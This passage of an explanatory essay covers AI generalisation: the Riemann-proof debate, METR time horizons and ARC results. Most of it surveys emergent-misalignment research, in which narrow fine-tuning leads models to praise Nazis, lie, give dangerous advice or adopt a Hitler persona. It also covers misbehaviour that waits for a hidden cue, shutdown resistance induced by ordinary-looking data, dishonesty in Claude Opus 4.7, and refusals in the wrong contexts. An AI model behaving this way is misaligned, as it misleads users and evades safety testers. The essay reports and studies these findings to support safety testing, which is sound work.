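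In posts from September to November 2026, Marcus asked how robust the models' symbolic descriptions are, and whether the gains extend beyond fields with checkable answers. Experimenters could answer the first question by changing a game's rules halfway through and counting how many actions a model needs to notice the change and correct its notes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, draws a more alarming conclusion from the limit to checkable answers. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. He adds that it is no longer reasonable to ask whether AI was only solving the famous problems that suited it, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign.

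Others treat the sceptical view as refuted. In his title, Aaronson jokingly calls the models "stochastic parrots", mocking a 2021 phrase for systems that merely recombine the text they have seen. The joke is fair against a strict version of that view, but it does not refute the claim that models recombine learned pieces in useful new ways.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object on different grounds in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They think a proof should be something mathematicians can understand and share, so that each can see for themselves why the theorem is true. A formal proof that only a machine can follow establishes the result without providing that insight. Aaronson agrees that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks may take years.

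This argument is about what mathematics is for, and it barely affects the evidence on generalisation. A correct proof of an open problem was not in the training data, whether or not anyone understands it. But understanding the proofs would tell us more about how the models found them. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson expects that mathematicians who grasped the ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers could use them for all sorts of new things. If so, the models had found ideas of general use. If each proof were instead a mass of special cases, it would look more like a bag of heuristics. Alpöge says that his and Claude's method easily extends to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which points towards ideas of general use.

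### Longer tasks

Cunningham also expects models to struggle with long tasks, since these are more likely to contain a rare part. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

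Suppose a model has the same chance of failing in each hour of work. That chance is 50 per cent with a one-hour horizon but only about 2.5 per cent with a 27-hour horizon, since 0.975 to the power of 27 is about 0.5. If rare parts of the work cause the failures, the parts a model fails on must have become about 20 times less common in under two years.

Cunningham could reply that developers have trained models on far more software tasks, so fewer parts of a task are now rare. That may be true, but a person who spends 27 hours on a programming task will usually run into something unfamiliar, and a model that always failed on unfamiliar parts would rarely finish. A more likely explanation is that models have become better at recovering. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again, so an unfamiliar part delays it instead of making it fail.

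The growth in time horizons is therefore evidence against the strict form of the theory, in which a model fails on anything rare. It doesn't show whether rarity still slows models down, because testing that requires comparing common and rare tasks of equal length.

### Tasks without a checker and learning from little

Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from tasks with a definite right answer. METR reports that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but it is much harder to tell by how much. A business plan or a policy may take years to succeed or fail, and the outcome may depend on luck. Training can't reward success at such work as reliably, and a model can't check its own attempts against the result. Models should do nearly as well at such work if mathematics and code taught them general procedures for reasoning, but much worse if they learned a great many rules specific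 to checkable fields. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal says it will test whether systems can invent new ideas instead of applying known ones.

It is also unclear whether models can learn from as little experience as people need. Astra learned each game in fewer actions than most people, but only after training on an enormous amount of material. A person reading at an ordinary speed without a break would need more than 80,000 years to read the training text of Llama 3. Chollet's measure counts prior training against a system, so Astra's low action counts do not establish that it learns efficiently overall.

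Small models trained only on the puzzles give some idea of what current methods can do without that head start. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small transformer that starts from random weights and learns from only about 1,000 puzzles. It solved 44 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7 per cent of the harder ARC-AGI-2. A newer model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached 35.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 competition. People start with priors too, from evolution and from years of seeing and handling objects, so neither comparison is exact. A closer comparison would train a model on about as much language and video as a child takes in by the age of ten, then give the model and the child the same unfamiliar games.

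## How far the effects of narrow training spread

If a model were a set of independent rules, extra training on one narrow subject would change little outside it. If the model relies on the same internal structure for many tasks, the training could also alter its behaviour on subjects the new data never mentions. Researchers test this by fine-tuning a trained model (training it further on a small dataset) and then testing it on other subjects. They need a control because fine-tuning can change weights throughout the network and impair its performance generally.

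### Insecure code and bad advice

In the best-known experiment, Betley and co-authors (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a programming request with code containing security flaws. The user had not asked for the flaws, and the assistant did not warn about them. When the researchers then asked questions unrelated to programming, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the new training data. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with human values or the developer's intentions.

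The often-quoted rate of 20 per cent comes from eight questions that the researchers chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives a rate of 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance, which is the fairer estimate.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe the two main controls in *Conditional misalignment*. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned. The second control is more informative because the model learned to write the same code whether or not users gave a legitimate purpose. The purpose changed only what the code implied about the character of an assistant who would write it.

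Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment in o3-mini. A reward is a single number, which carries much less information than a written example, so the model probably already had most of what it needed to behave this way.

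### A villain among the features

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues separated the activity in GPT-4o's middle layer into 2.1 million features, each of which responds to a recurring pattern in text. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and tested the effect of changing each one. The most influential feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them.

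One proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice could then teach it thousands of separate mistakes, or it could strengthen the model's tendency to imitate a character who would make them. The second change would be simpler, but the model would also pick up the character's other habits.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found stories about villains and domination. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, also apply the idea to ordinary assistants. They think training after the first stage selects and refines one character, the Assistant, but they are unsure how complete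 this account is.

In a December 2025 follow-up, Betley and co-authors called such effects "weird generalization". In one experiment, training on outdated bird names led a model to behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century. In another, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, together with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. The model still identified itself as ChatGPT without that format, but with it, according to Dubiński and colleagues, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time, and 11 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Training on a few biographical details therefore led the model to adopt a whole character, but only when the prompt asked for that format.

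### How reliable and how broad the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it much less reliable in open models. Only two of the 12 they tested became misaligned in both of their training runs, and each of those two had more than 200 billion weights. Misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. Stopping training early avoided it and kept, on average, 93 per cent of what the model had learned of the task. The effect also depends on which version of a model is trained. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same insecure code made some saved versions of a model more misaligned and others slightly safer.

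Where misalignment does occur, it weakens with distance from the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured, before fine-tuning, how closely a model's internal activity on each question resembled its activity on the fine-tuning examples. After fine-tuning, the model gave less malicious answers to less similar questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between dissimilarity and maliciousness. They averaged over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so the link for a single question is probably weaker. Models told to act evil showed no consistent trend of this kind, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to a uniformly evil character.

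Li and colleagues also doubt that all misaligned models share one internal direction for malice. In their test, a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing the misalignment direction found in that model reduced the rate to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent. This conflicts less than it seems to with the work of Wang and colleagues, who found ten influential features that different datasets activated in different mixtures, with insecure code producing the most distinctive mixture. The evidence fits several overlapping structures better than a single structure shared by all misaligned models.

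Some of the apparent switching may also be superficial. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with only 120 examples of secure code, which suggested that the original character was easy to bring back. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly fast recovery in a model with 14 billion weights, but the recovery largely disappeared once the researchers made the good answers as short as the bad ones. The model had apparently responded partly to length. The exact rates are also uncertain, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that they shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

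### Behaviour that waits for a cue

Training that seems to remove misalignment may only confine it to certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which involved fish and contained poison. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user said they felt bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7 per cent of the time when the user said they felt bored on a fishing trip.

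Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced the same pattern. With 20 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, but the rate was 22 per cent when it was asked to write its answer inside a programming template. The classroom control also produced more misalignment than it had first appeared to. GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class, though GPT-4o hardly did so at all.

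In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what determines whether a behaviour stays in the context where it was learned. They fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, such as flattering the user or always mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 standing instructions. Behaviours learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while those learned under some more unusual instructions stayed confined to those instructions. The more the model's internal activity under an instruction differed from its default activity, the narrower the spread, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another.

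To test whether this was causal, they first trained a model to respond under a "playful" instruction as it would by default, then taught it to flatter. Without the first step, the flattery rate was 26 percentage points higher under the playful instruction than under others. With it, the gap was 6 points. Matching responses under the playful instruction to those of other personas instead also reduced the gap, to 11–14 points, so closeness to the default explains only part of the change.

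ChatGPT once offered a "Nerdy" personality, and its training accidentally rewarded metaphors about creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other responses, so the habit depended heavily on context. Although only Nerdy responses earned the reward, mentions without the Nerdy instruction rose during training by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. A model's behaviour can therefore depend strongly on a context and still spread beyond it.

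### Mathematics, code and languages

Useful skills also spread unevenly. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) compared more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most gains in mathematics did not carry over to other subjects. It also compared two ways of training one model on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning improved the model's performance in other subjects too, whereas imitating worked solutions often made it worse at them. This resembles the earlier result in which reinforcement learning on strings of letters improved a model's performance on number puzzles. Reinforcement learning may teach more general procedures, or it may just do less damage to the model's existing abilities.

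A gain can also extend to new questions without extending to a new subject. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on close copies of some questions from a benchmark. The model's score on those questions rose from 55 to 74 per cent, and its score on the benchmark's other questions rose almost as much, from 51 to 69 per cent. Fine-tuning without the copies raised the score on the other questions only to 59 per cent. The model had learned something the benchmark's questions have in common, which could be a useful method or merely the style of the questions.

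The clearest evidence of shared structure in useful skills comes from how models handle different languages. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, examined how the model gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same internal features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while separate features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym instead in each language. The model therefore doesn't need to learn what an opposite is separately for each language. But even when languages share common concepts, a rare fact learned in one may be unavailable in another, just as models that learned "A is B" could not always recall "B is A".

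### Habits or character

These results matter for safety training because, on the rule view, good behaviour may be a collection of responses tied to particular contexts. Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set out in 2022, describes values in this way. A "shard" is an influence on decisions that past rewards have strengthened and that becomes active in situations similar to those where the rewards occurred. A child who has often enjoyed juice may come to want it when they see a carton, without having a general goal of maximising pleasure. Turner and Pope argue that a reward strengthens whatever produced the action at the time, so training need not create a single goal for all situations. If so, an assistant that learned honesty only in conversations might not be honest when managing a company's servers.

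*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) supports this account. It describes a search for trained behaviours that leading models use in the wrong contexts, such as refusing a request they should accept. These were not rare accidents, since the search found them in every model tested and rewording the prompts only slightly reduced them.

On the algorithm view, training may instead instil one general disposition. Thousands of honest answers can be described more briefly by a single honest character than by thousands of separate rules, so a training method with a simplicity bias should favour the character. Such a disposition would also cover situations that nobody had thought to include in the training data. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) partly supports this, reporting that training on the reason for a behaviour can help the behaviour generalise. But it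 also found that later training on harmless data could erase a trained behaviour while leaving the model's abilities intact, so a general disposition may not last.

A mixture of the two accounts seems more likely than either alone, in which a model has some broad characters and learns conditional rules about when to use them. Training on bad car advice leads to suggestions of bank robbery, which is hard to explain with separate rules. But a single disposition can't explain why a fishing trip matters. Zhao and colleagues saw both influences when they trained a small model to accept harmful requests. The trained model accepted all of them by default and 26 per cent when explicitly told to refuse, whereas the original model had accepted none.

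### What this means for safety tests

If good behaviour depends on local rules, a safety test provides evidence only about the kinds of situation it samples. Suppose a cue appears in one conversation in 10,000 and triggers misbehaviour a quarter of the time. A test of 10,000 random conversations would have only about a 22 per cent chance of catching a bad answer. Testers can improve their chances by writing prompts that resemble the riskiest parts of the training data, as Dubiński and colleagues did, but they need to know what those parts are.

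If the structure is shared, a flaw in one part of the training data can affect behaviour in very different areas, so testers need to look well beyond the subject of the training. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* reports that Anthropic removed a training component on business skills and resisting hostile agents after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7.

People can't reliably spot such problems by reading the data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built an automated search that found 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects on behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who were shown a sample of 64 datasets identified a side effect in 63 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 50. A leading language model did so in 86 per cent. The search selected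 for surprising effects, so these figures don't show how often ordinary training data causes such problems.

Measurements during training may help more. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that how strongly a persona appears in the subject it was trained on often predicts how strongly it will appear in others. The model's internal activity can also give an early warning. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored zero on their test of misaligned answers. But they already knew which feature to watch, which a developer facing an unknown flaw would not.
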